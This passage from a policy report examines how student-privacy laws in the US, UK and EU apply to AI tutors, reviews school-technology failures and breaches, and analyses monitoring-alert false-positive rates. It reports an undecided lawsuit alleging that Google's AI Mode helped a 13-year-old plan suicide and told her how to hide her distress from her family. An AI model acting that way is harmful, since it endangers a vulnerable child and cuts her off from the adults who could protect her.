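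Suppliers could avoid the problem by asking parents to accept the terms themselves. In May 2026 a federal court in California sent six children's privacy claims against Roku, a streaming company, to arbitration because their parents had accepted its terms, according to the National Law Review's *CLICK, AGREE, AND YOUR KIDS ARE BOUND* (2026). But *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that somebody would have to check each parent's identity and that fewer children would end up using the product.

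### FERPA and direct control

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) regulates schools rather than companies, and protects pupils of every age. Schools that receive money from the Department of Education must let parents see their children's education records, and can't release those records without a parent's written consent unless an exception applies. These rights pass to the student at 18, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains.

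An education record is material that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that papers pupils had graded for one another weren't yet education records. The court took "maintain" to suggest keeping a record in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. A supplier's saved chats are much like records in such a database. A chat that the supplier deletes as soon as a student closes the window might not be an education record, in which case her parents would have no right to see it, and no copy would exist.

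Schools rarely ask for written consent before using software, because they rely on FERPA's school official exception. This lets a school share records with staff who need them for their work. The department's regulations extend it to outside companies on three conditions:

- the company does a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees
- the school has "direct control" over how the company uses and keeps the records
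- the company uses the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and doesn't pass them on without authority

An AI tutor's supplier should easily meet the first condition, because schools already employ people to tutor. Under the department's guidance, a district can establish direct control through a contract, or even online terms of service, that limits how the company may use, protect and delete the records. The district doesn't need to be able to inspect or operate the supplier's systems. A supplier that accepted the contract rider's limits on training and its list of companies would probably qualify. A teacher who pasted the same essay into a personal chatbot account would be in a much weaker position, because the school would have no agreement with that company.

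The developer is harder to fit into the exception because the district has no contract with it and can control it only through the supplier. FERPA lets a company share records further on the school's behalf, as long as the next recipient also qualifies and keeps to the same purpose. A supplier that binds its developer to the district's terms can reasonably argue that the developer qualifies. That would be harder to argue if the supplier accepted the developer's standard terms, under which the developer decides how long to keep prompts and may read some of them to enforce its usage policy. Zero data retention is the simplest solution, since the developer then has no stored records for the district to control.

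Families can't sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), so enforcement falls mainly to a small office in the Department of Education. The department can ultimately withhold federal money, and a company that misuses records can lose access to a school's records for at least five years. The department has recently been more willing to threaten schools over parents' rights. Deseret News (2026) reports that the department warned California it could lose $4.9 billion a year in a dispute over records of pupils' gender identity, and California sued in response. The department hasn't made a comparable threat over an AI tool.

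### State laws that bind suppliers

Some states put duties directly on the supplier. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014 applies to companies whose services are designed and marketed for schools, whether or not they have a contract with one. They can't sell pupils' information, use it to target advertising, or build profiles of pupils for purposes outside school. They must delete it when a school asks. They may use information that no longer identifies a pupil to improve their products. The invented district's supplier would have these duties in California, but the developer of its AI model probably wouldn't, because it offers the model to businesses of every kind.

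New York's Education Law 2-d forbids a school's contractors to sell pupils' data or use it for marketing, and the state's regulations apply the same duties to subcontractors. An AI developer that handles pupils' essays for a tutoring company under contract to a school would therefore have those duties too. The state can fine a contractor or bar it from receiving pupils' data for up to five years.

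Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act, which lawmakers strengthened from July 2021, requires a school district to have a written agreement with each supplier and to publish a list of its suppliers, the kinds of data they receive and any subcontractors. The girl's parents could look up the tutor and find out which developers might receive her essays. But the district can meet the subcontractor requirement by linking to the supplier's web page, which the supplier can change without the parents noticing.

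The California and Illinois laws predate classroom chatbots, and states are now deciding how far to let suppliers train AI on pupils' data. Willis reported in November that New Mexico's education department had proposed a privacy rule that would allow some AI training and wouldn't apply to existing contracts (*New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, 2026). Districts that had already signed up for an AI product would have to rely on the terms they had negotiated.

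### Controllers and processors

European law divides responsibility for personal data according to who makes the decisions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. The UK kept these definitions after leaving the EU.

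An English school is normally the controller of what pupils type into an AI tutor. The supplier is its processor, and the developer is a further processor working under the supplier. As controller, the school must have a legal basis for using the data, tell pupils what it collects, and answer requests for copies. If the supplier uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for those purposes and needs its own legal basis.

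Consent matters much less in the UK and EU than in the United States. A state school can usually rely on its public task of educating children, so it doesn't need a parent's or pupil's consent to use an AI tutor. Consent would be a weak basis anyway, because a pupil who can't refuse hasn't freely agreed. When a company offers an online service directly to children and relies on consent, children in the UK can give it themselves from age 13. EU countries can set that age anywhere from 13 to 16.

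### The Austrian decisions on Microsoft

A company's role in handling data doesn't always match the one its contract gives it. In 2023 the father of a pupil at an Austrian secondary school asked for the data that Microsoft 365 Education, which includes Word and Teams, held about his child. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reports that Microsoft referred the family to the school, which couldn't see that data. In June 2024, with help from the privacy group noyb, the family filed a complaint about the school, the regional education authority, the education ministry and Microsoft.

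The ministry had negotiated a framework contract with Microsoft, and the school's head chose the product in 2018 from several that the ministry offered. At a hearing in January 2025, the ministry's representatives couldn't explain which cookies the software placed on pupils' devices, or what Microsoft meant by using data for "business modeling". The regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), formed the impression that Microsoft hadn't disclosed everything during the negotiations.

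In its decision of October 9, 2025, the regulator held that the school and the ministry were joint controllers and had broken the law by giving the pupil incomplete information and an incomplete copy of the data. Their inability to access some of the data themselves was no defense. The regulator gave them ten weeks to obtain it and required Microsoft to help.

Microsoft argued that it was only a processor. The regulator agreed that it might be a processor when it only provided the software, but found that it also used data for its own purposes, including internal reporting, business modeling and fighting fraud. It was a controller for those purposes, and it too had broken the law. The regulator gave it four weeks to explain these uses in language a child could understand, and to disclose whether it had sent the pupil's data to companies such as LinkedIn and OpenAI, whose names had appeared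 in the technical logs. The school and the ministry weren't responsible for what Microsoft did in its own interest after receiving the data. The regulator dismissed the complaint against the regional authority, which had played no part.

Microsoft appealed on November 11, 2025, and noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, lists the appeal as pending. In a second decision, in January 2026, the regulator found that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on the pupil's device without a legal basis and gave the company four weeks to stop. The school and the ministry said they hadn't known about the cookies, according to noyb (2026). Microsoft told heise online (*Not allowed*) that its product met all the required data protection standards.

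By the same reasoning, an AI developer that reads pupils' conversations to enforce its usage policy is arguably pursuing its own purpose, much as Microsoft was when it used data to fight fraud. A regulator could then hold the developer directly responsible to the child for that use, even without a contract between them. This would differ significantly from the American approach, in which the developer's duties depend mostly on what the supplier has agreed. But that reasoning is one national regulator's view, which the Austrian courts may overturn and UK regulators don't have to follow.

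The decision also leaves schools with more work than some can do. Long before it, a noyb lawyer complained in *Microsoft violates children's privacy* that under Microsoft's system a school "would have to audit Microsoft". The regulator has confirmed that Microsoft shares the responsibility, but a school that chooses software still has to explain it to pupils. An English school that adopts an AI tutor should therefore ask the supplier, before signing, which purposes for using pupils' data the supplier and the developer consider their own.

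### The essay and the secret

The table applies these laws to the 11-year-old's essay. The first three rows assume that the invented district uses a commercial supplier, and the last row assumes a state school in Europe.

| Law | Who may collect it | Who may keep it | Who may reuse it | Who can have it deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Supplier, if the district authorizes it or a parent consents | Supplier, while the educational purpose requires it | Supplier, for the school's benefit only | The district, or a parent who gave consent |
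| FERPA | No rule on what a child types | District, and companies under its direct control | Those companies, only for the purpose the district set | Nobody has a right to deletion |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Supplier, for school purposes | Supplier, within the law and its contract | Supplier, but not for advertising or sale | Usually the district |
| EU and UK data protection law | School, through its supplier | School, for a period it can justify | Supplier or developer only with its own legal basis | The pupil can ask, but the school can sometimes refuse |

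None of these laws would stop the girl from typing the secret. The supplier could collect it lawfully because it arrived with her homework, although neither the supplier nor the school had any use for it. A well-designed tutor could leave such details out of its memory and its summaries for teachers. England's Department for Education comes closest to requiring this, through its limits on what tutors retain.

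The legal position might be different if the tutor had asked. Another US law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, requires a parent's consent before a school makes a pupil take a survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals certain private matters, including illegal behavior and a family's psychological problems. In its annual letter to schools in August 2026, the Department of Education treated any survey on those subjects as compulsory and therefore as needing written consent, a stricter position that the Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026) describes as a shift in interpretation. A tutor that replied "Why couldn't your family go away?" and stored the answer would be asking about a family's private life, but a single friendly question is hardly a survey. A supplier that programmed its tutor to ask every pupil about life at home would be taking a much bigger risk.

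Under FERPA, the girl's father could probably read the essay. If the district or its supplier had saved the chat, he could ask to see it, and the district would have to show it to him within 45 days (Cole, 2021, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*). He would learn that she had broken her promise. FERPA has no general exception for records that a child wants to keep from a parent. A teacher's private notes are exempt if only the teacher and a substitute can see them, but a chat that the supplier and administrators can open is not. So a child who confides in the tutor may have less privacy from her parents than one who talks to a teacher who takes private notes.

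In England, the right to see the data belongs to the girl. Her father could use it for her if she was too young to understand it, but an 11-year-old might be old enough. If she goes to a school maintained by a local authority, her parents have a separate right to see her educational record, though the school can withhold some information, for example if disclosing it would be likely to cause serious harm. Parents have no equivalent right at academies, which are state schools that run independently of local authorities. The information about the theft gets stricter protection under UK law because it concerns a criminal offence. That information is the father's personal data too, so he may have some right of his own to see it.

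Parents could also struggle to get the chat deleted. FERPA lets them challenge a record that is inaccurate or misleading, but the story about the theft is true. The district should ask the supplier to delete the chat unless state public-records rules require the district to keep it for a time. If the developer had its own copy, the supplier would have to pass the request on or wait for the developer's retention period to end.

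Reuse is the hardest to undo, because deleting the essay doesn't remove whatever a model has already learned from it. A supplier in California might remove the girl's name and use the essay to improve its tutor, but the essay could still identify the family if it mentions the shop and the town. In England the girl also owns the copyright in her essay, and the Department for Education expects schools to get permission before anyone trains AI on pupils' original work. For a child, that means asking a parent. The FTC could order the company to delete any model trained on the essay, as it ordered Edmodo to do, but only after somebody found out about the training.

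## What past failures of school technology show

Schools have used other software for years, and some of it has failed on a very large scale. This record matters because people who want schools to be the main gatekeepers for AI assume that schools do the job reasonably well. Most of the well-documented failures involve pupils' records rather than anything a chatbot told a child, but they are still useful evidence about who could have prevented the harm.

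### inBloom

inBloom was a US nonprofit that ran a shared online store for pupils' records, so that schools could connect their teaching software to one system instead of many. It launched in February 2013 with $100 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, as Herold (2017) recounts, and several states joined.

Parents feared that companies would buy inBloom's student data to target advertising, or that an old record would damage a child's prospects. According to Data & Society's *The Legacy of inBloom* (2017), inBloom had no strong answer ready, and its large public launch left it little room to fix mistakes quietly. States left one by one. New York's 2014 budget ordered the state to end its relationship with inBloom, and on April 21 the chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, announced that inBloom would close (WNYC's *Sun Sets on Controversial Student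 Data Project inBloom* (2014)).

Nobody had reported a theft or misuse of inBloom's data. In its closing letter, which School Library Journal quoted, the organization complained that New York's law would restrict even companies that protected records better than existing systems did. Supporters could therefore argue that fear had shut down a safer system, and critics that parents had stopped a dangerous one in time, but inBloom closed too early for anyone to find out who was right.

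The state education departments could have refused to join inBloom, but they changed their minds only after parents, school boards and politicians objected. The dispute led to more than 400 state bills on pupils' data. The New York budget that ended the state's work with inBloom also created Education Law 2-d, which now binds schools' suppliers. But schools went on storing pupils' records with commercial suppliers, and hackers later broke into two of those suppliers.

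### The Illuminate and PowerSchool breaches

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to track students' progress. In late December 2021, a hacker gained access to its cloud databases holding the personal data of 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that the hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier, and that Illuminate took nearly two years to tell some districts about the breach.

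As in the Edmodo case, schools had relied on a promise they couldn't easily check, here Illuminate's promise to keep the data secure. A district that sent Illuminate a security questionnaire would probably have received reassuring answers, because finding a forgotten login requires inspecting the company's systems.

Regulators responded slowly. California, Connecticut and New York reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate in November 2025, almost four years after the breach, as CyberInsider reported. The FTC finalized its order in June 2026. Illuminate must delete data it doesn't need, publish how long it keeps the rest, and get regular outside security assessments, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The final order limits data collection and retention more strictly than the FTC first proposed, partly because the privacy group EPIC had asked for stricter limits (*FTC Finalizes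 Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026).

The breach at PowerSchool, which sells the software many schools use to keep their main record of each pupil, was much larger. In December 2024 hackers took data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, and the company told the public about a month later, as Raymond reported for Reuters. The stolen records included Social Security numbers, medical information and special education plans, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton, a law firm that represents people suing the company. The plaintiffs allege that the hackers used the login of a contractor's employee, and that PowerSchool discovered the theft only when the hackers demanded a ransom.

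PowerSchool paid a ransom, but in 2025 somebody used the data to extort money from schools directly. North Carolina officials told Education Week (2025) that neither the state nor its districts could have prevented the hack. They had an obvious reason to say so, but they were probably right about the break-in itself, because a district cannot manage the logins of its supplier's contractors. But a district can reduce the damage by keeping less data. Toronto's school board said some of the records at risk went back to 1985, and a school rarely needs to keep a former pupil's medical details online for decades.

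In October 2025, a court sentenced Matthew Lane, a college student who had pleaded guilty to the hacking, to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). The civil suit also blames Bain, the private equity firm that bought a majority of PowerSchool in 2024, for sending security work to contractors with weak protections. If that is true, an owner that few school boards would have thought to ask about was among those best able to prevent the theft.

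### The AllHere chatbot in Los Angeles

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district unveiled Ed, a chatbot meant to guide pupils and their families through school services and suggest ways for each pupil to improve. A start-up called AllHere built it under a five-year contract worth $6 million. Three months later AllHere had mostly shut down and the district switched Ed off, having paid about half the contract price, according to Privacy International's *$3 million chatbot lasts three months in LA schools*.

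That November, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding its investors. They alleged that she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and falsely named New York City's schools as a customer. The accusations concern what she told investors, not what she told the district (U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*).

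The district might have found some warning signs by asking for audited accounts and calling other districts AllHere said it worked with. But investors who had put in nearly $10 million missed the alleged fraud until they and an outside accountant came across it by accident. It would have been safer to assume that a young company might fail, try the chatbot in a few schools, and pay in stages as each part worked.

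The district may have had adequate rules on data but failed to enforce them. Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere manager, said the company's privacy and security practices broke both district policy and its contract, according to Privacy International's *LA schools investigate problems with AI chatbot*. If Whiteley was right, a stricter contract would have made little difference unless the district had checked what AllHere was doing.

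Stephen Aguilar, an AI expert at the University of Southern California, acknowledged that start-ups often promise too much but said that responsibility "rests with the school district" (Futurism). That seems fairer here than it would be for PowerSchool, because Los Angeles is the country's second-largest district and had commissioned the product itself. A district that has publicly staked its reputation on a tool also has a strong reason to overlook its problems, which makes it a poor gatekeeper. The Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was promoting Ed at public events with Smith-Griffin and called it "unprecedented in American public education" (LA School Report).

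In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters, and the school board put him on leave. He resigned in June. The investigation appears to relate to the AllHere contract, but the authorities have given no details, according to AP's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). KSTE's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026) reported that Carvalho denied wrongdoing and had not been charged when he resigned.

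### Harmful output from AI that schools provided

Ed failed because its maker collapsed, and nobody has shown that it gave a child a dangerous answer. There is little public evidence of such answers from any school's AI tool. The two most serious reports from 2025 and 2026 are a well-documented case of sexualized images and a lawsuit that no court has decided.

In December 2025, a fourth-grade class at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to write a book report on Pippi Longstocking and either draw a cover or make one with AI. One girl asked Adobe Express for Education, which her teacher had provided, for long stockings and a red-headed girl with braids. The software produced images of women in lingerie and bikinis. Her father contacted other parents, who got similar results on their children's school laptops, according to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary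 school*.

Adobe had advertised the product's AI in 2024 as designed to be safe for the classroom. It changed the software within 24 hours of the complaint, but its vice president for education didn't answer a question about how the company had vetted the tool. TCEA, a Texas education technology association, had vouched for the product's compliance with privacy law, which has no bearing on the images a tool produces.

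Vetting would probably have caught this fault. Several parents reproduced it without any technical skill, so a teacher who had tried the assignment the evening before might well have seen it too. California's guidance urges schools to vet AI tools, but one expert complained that it doesn't explain how, and the state can't make districts follow it.

The lawsuit concerns a 13-year-old from Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma. Her parents sued Google in early November 2026, and the case moved to federal court later that month. They allege that from December 2025 she held long conversations on her school laptop with AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search. By March she was sending it thousands of messages a month. It allegedly told her that she had several serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and advised her on hiding her distress from her family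 (EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026)).

Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, according to AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). AI Mode was still available because it was part of the search engine, and school administrators had complained that Google gave them no way to turn it off, as *The New York Times* (2026) reported. The school's monitoring software eventually flagged a document titled "Funeral". The family's lawyers say the alert went to a counselor who had left nine months earlier. Emma's parents reached her in time, and she now has weekly therapy.

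Google says it is reviewing the claims and takes them seriously, and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. The parents' lawyers will have to prove that the chatbot caused or worsened the crisis, which is difficult when a teenager's mental health changes over several months. If their account of the laptop is accurate, though, the school did its job as a gatekeeper by blocking two chatbots, but the girl still got access to a third through a product the school had approved for finding web pages. Google's new default doesn't prevent this, because a school that turns Search back on still gets the AI.

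In a milder dispute in Bend, Oregon, the AI supplier became more cautious than the school district that was supposed to supervise it. Parents collected more than a thousand signatures in about three weeks against heavy use of screens and AI tools in class. The supplier, MagicSchool, withdrew a chatbot with a human-like persona from pupils, leaving them a version with a neutral, robotic voice. School leaders then defended the tool, according to OPB's *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (2026).

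Researchers testing chatbots have found many more harmful answers than schools have reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted 638 harmful responses from ChatGPT to testers posing as 13-year-olds (Education Week, 2025). The group tested the ordinary consumer chatbot, so its results are a reason to worry about teenagers at home but only indirect evidence about school tools.

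### What would have prevented each failure

The table lists what would have prevented each failure. For inBloom, the failure is the project's collapse, since nobody reported harm to a child.

| Failure | Better vetting | Better settings | Better contract | Change by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inBloom closes, 2014 | Perhaps, if states had consulted parents before joining | No | Perhaps, with firm limits on who could use the data | Perhaps, by starting small |
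| Illuminate breach, 2021 | Unlikely without an inspection | No | No, but it could have reduced the data at risk and sped up notice | Yes, by cancelling old logins |
| AllHere collapses, 2024 | Perhaps, with financial checks and a small trial | No | It could have reduced the loss through staged payments | Yes, with honest accounts, if the charges are true |
| PowerSchool breach, 2024 | Unlikely | No, though deleting old records would have limited the damage | No, for the same reason as Illuminate | Yes, by securing contractors' logins |
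| Adobe images, 2025 | Probably, by trying the assignment first | Yes, if the school had kept image generation off | Perhaps, with new AI features off by default | Yes, and Adobe made one within a day |
| AI Mode, 2025–26 (alleged) | No, the school had already refused two chatbots | Google offered no switch; an outside filter might have worked | Google was unlikely to agree | Yes, with a switch or better safeguards |

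The breaches are strong evidence for putting security duties on suppliers. Thousands of districts could have asked Illuminate and PowerSchool careful questions and still have lost their data, while each company could have fixed the weakness in its own system for all of them. The Adobe case is better evidence for using schools as gatekeepers, because a school can test a tool on its own homework assignments with very little time or money. AllHere is more of a warning about how a district buys software than about AI.

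Emma's case matters most for AI tutors but is also the least certain. A school with capable programmers might have hidden AI Mode, as Fairfax County did with Google's AI summaries, but a small district would struggle to do so.

### Harms that nobody counts

All six cases are known because something went publicly wrong, whereas a gatekeeper's successes usually go unreported. Denver's school district blocked ChatGPT on school devices and its Wi-Fi because of group chats for up to twenty people and OpenAI's plans to allow adult content (Westword's *Denver Schools Block Student ChatGPT Access*). The block may have prevented bullying, or pupils may have kept using ChatGPT on their phones at home. Finding out would require comparing Denver with similar districts that didn't block it.

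Schools also have good reasons not to publish failures. A report might identify a child, frighten parents or help someone sue. The Adobe case became public because a father contacted other families. If he had complained only to the teacher, the company might have fixed the fault without anyone outside the school hearing about it.

Data breaches are easier to find than cases of chatbots giving pupils bad advice, because every US state has a law requiring companies to notify people about certain breaches. According to K-12 Dive, 82% of K-12 schools said they had experienced a cyber incident between July 2023 and December 2024. There is no comparable figure for bad chatbot advice, since no general law requires anyone to report it.

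This makes it risky to apply the lessons of the breaches directly to AI tutors. Schools could do little to protect PowerSchool's network, but a school that knows a pupil well could help a lot when she tells a tutor that she has stopped eating. The best-documented failures are therefore where schools have the least to contribute. An advocate of school gatekeeping can fairly say that the table's last column, on changes by the supplier, would look weaker if the other cases were conversations rather than thefts.

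Volunteers have tried to collect AI failures in public databases, but these depend heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on AllHere includes several reports, among them *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The entry's title gives the cost of the company's chatbot, Ed, to Los Angeles as $6 million, though the district had paid about half of that. Readers would need other sources to learn which settings Ed had or whether anyone had tested it with pupils in distress.

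### What incident reports would have to record

A useful report would have to contain enough detail to show which party could have acted. For a harmful answer from a school's AI tool, that would mean recording at least:

- the product, the model version and the system prompt, with the date each last changed
- the settings in force, who chose them, and which ones the school had no power to change
- whether the pupil was using a school account or device, and at what time of day
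- what the pupil asked and how the tool replied, kept confidential
- who received an alert, how soon, and what they did
- whether the supplier or another school had already seen the same fault
- what fixed the problem, and who made the fix

Dates of changes would show whether the school had tested the version that failed. The record of settings would show whether a school left a protection off or never had the choice. In Emma's case, it would settle whether anyone at her school could have turned AI Mode off, which her parents' lawyers and Google may otherwise spend months arguing over.

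The reports would also need to include usage figures, such as how many pupils used the tool and how many conversations they had. Ten harmful answers would be alarming in ten thousand conversations but might be the best any supplier could manage in a hundred million. Researchers would also need to know which districts had refused or withdrawn a tool, to compare them with districts that had kept it.

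Even then, the comparison would have to be large. Suppose a tutor gives a dangerous answer once every two million conversations, the rate used earlier for the invented district, and careful vetting halves that rate. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 65 careful districts and 65 careless ones, each with 20,000 pupils, for a full school year. That assumes schools find every dangerous answer. If schools found only one in ten, researchers would need about ten times as many districts.

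A district can't do this alone, and a supplier has an incentive to play down its own failures. The two would have to file separate reports on the same event, because the supplier knows what the model did and the school knows what happened to the child. If the supplier doesn't keep conversations, the school would also have to save the relevant conversation before it disappeared.

The FTC's order already requires Illuminate to tell the agency about certain security incidents, and from December 2027 the EU will require providers of high-risk education systems to report serious incidents. The order covers only data, and the EU rule may not cover a chatbot that explains homework but doesn't affect a pupil's grades. To settle who makes the better gatekeeper, a state would have to extend reporting to chatbot conversations.

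Fear of lawsuits would probably keep many schools and suppliers from reporting candidly. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. Schools and suppliers could have similar protection for what they tell a national body that collects reports, as long as they still had to tell the child's parents.

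## Monitoring pupils' conversations and acting on warnings

Few children in trouble will report a dangerous conversation themselves, so schools and suppliers usually depend on software that scans what pupils type and alerts an adult. Schools have to decide how closely to monitor pupils and who will act on alerts that arrive late at night.

Many young people ask chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones, according to a survey described in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026). A pupil may do the same with an AI algebra tutor if it is already open, even though it wasn't designed for those conversations.

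### What England expects a tutor to detect

Under England's product standards of January 2026, an AI tool should record what pupils type and what it replies. It should alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or discloses something that suggests she is at risk. If it blocks content, it should explain why in words suited to the pupil's age and tell her where to get help.

The standards also list signs of distress in a pupil's words, such as a mention of suicide, depression or paranoia, or a phrase like "no one will help". Other signs come from how the pupil uses the tool, including a sudden rise in requests for help, repeated refusals to end a session, and a spike in use at night. The Department for Education expects a graded response, from showing the pupil a support page to alerting the school's safeguarding lead. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, said well-known cases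 had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm, as Chantler-Hicks reported in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*.

The department also wants regular reports on every pupil, including those who show no sign of distress. The reports should cover how long pupils use the tool, how often they have it think for them, and how much personal and emotional information they share, but not what that information is. A teacher might learn that a quiet boy tells his AI math tutor more about his feelings than anyone else in the class does. The teacher might then offer him a kind word, but he could also feel watched. The department tries to limit the intrusion by restricting the data to authorized staff and to the purposes of monitoring and safeguarding.

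Under *Filtering and monitoring*, the department's core standard for schools, a school's safeguarding lead handles concerns that monitoring raises. Staff should get weekly reports of incidents and immediate reports of high-risk ones. The school must also tell everyone on its network that it monitors them, and check that its systems work on devices that pupils take home. Since September 1, 2026, statutory safeguarding guidance has required a yearly review of filtering and monitoring, according to *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), by the online safety charity SWGfL.

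### What monitoring software has done in American schools

For years, American schools have used similar software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed to scan pupils' searches, emails and documents for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. An AI tutor's own alerts cover only pupils' use of the tutor, but both systems have to distinguish a child in danger from one writing a sad story.

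Monitoring is now normal in American schools, though many parents don't know about it. In *Hand in Hand*, a national survey run in summer 2025 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 89% of teachers in grades six to 12 said their school monitored pupils' online activity. Only half the parents said their child's school did.

The best public figures come from two school districts. One is Vancouver, in Washington state, which has about 22,000 pupils and uses Gaggle. The software sends anything worrying to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the district if they think it may be serious. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the total, were the subject of an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. Many alerts were serious, but one pupil ended up in the principal's office because of a mildly violent short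 story.

The monitoring company Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. Lurye (2025) notes in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that monitoring companies keep such figures private, so outsiders see them only when a school keeps its own count.

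Staff who use the software say it has helped children. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until an alert arrives. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the school police chief in Neosho, Missouri, believes some pupils have stayed in school because they got services they needed. In Neosho, GoGuardian staff screen alerts before the school sees them.

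These accounts are credible, but nobody has shown that the software reduces suicide. Gaggle has claimed in its marketing that it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF points out that this number rests on the company's own measures. A 2023 study by the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Its co-author Benjamin Boudreaux said more alerts wouldn't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one extra counselor.

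Some alerts have also reached the police. In 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee responded to friends' teasing about her tan with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and she couldn't talk to her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

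In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. CDT's *Off Task* (2023) found that 38% of teachers knew of a pupil whom law enforcement had contacted because of monitoring. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* reports that immigration officers have also contacted pupils after the software flagged them. CDT's 2025 survey found that these harms persisted but had not become more common since the previous school year.

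### How many alerts would be real

False alarms are unavoidable when a detector looks for something rare. Suppose 40 of the invented district's 20,000 pupils are in crisis in a given month, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At these invented rates, it would flag 36 pupils who are in crisis and about 200 who are not.

The detector would catch 36 of the 40 pupils in crisis. It would also flag about 200 (1%) of the 19,960 pupils who were not in crisis. Only 36 of the 236 alerts, or about 15%, would be real. The table shows how these results change with the error rate when everything else stays the same.

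| Other pupils wrongly flagged each month | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 36 | 100 | 27% |
| 1% | 36 | 200 | 15% |
| 2% | 36 | 399 | 8% |
| 5% | 36 | 998 | 3% |

Catching more of the children in crisis hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. If the detector caught 99% of these children instead of 90%, about 17% of alerts would be real. The false alarm rate matters much more, because there are 499 pupils who are not in crisis for every one who is.

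A 1% error rate per pupil is also hard to achieve because it requires a much lower error rate per conversation. If each pupil has two conversations a week with the tutor, the detector processes about 160,000 conversations a month. To keep the number of wrongly flagged pupils to 200, it could make a false flag in only about one conversation in 800.

At half an hour each, 236 alerts a month would take 118 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time job. At a 5% error rate, the district would need three full-time people. They would spend most of their time talking to children flagged by mistake, for example for writing about Sylvia Plath, and would probably start to skim the alerts.

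The invented rates are plausible. They would produce about 2,800 alerts a year, covering 14% of pupils if no pupil came up twice, compared with 10% in Vancouver. In Lawrence, more than a third of alerts were something other than a nonissue, which is better than the 15% in the invented example. But Gaggle's reviewers had already removed some false alarms there, and an alert can deserve attention without involving a crisis. The Lawrence figures also don't measure how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

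A trained person who reads each alert before it reaches the school can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. If that person dismissed 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismissed one real alert in 20, the school would get about 34 real alerts and 20 false ones. But two more children in crisis would go unnoticed, and a stranger would be reading pupils' private messages. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) found that only six of the 14 American monitoring companies studied reported having a human review team.

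Another way to check an alert is to ask the pupil. When Alongside, a wellness chatbot for pupils, detects a risk of serious harm, it asks the pupil whether this is right. If she says yes and confirms a severe problem, it directs her to a hotline, helps her write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If she says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours, as *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes. The question gives the pupil some say in what happens. But a frightened child may well answer no, and 24 hours is a long time to wait for that review if she is in danger.

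### Seeing a warning and failing to act

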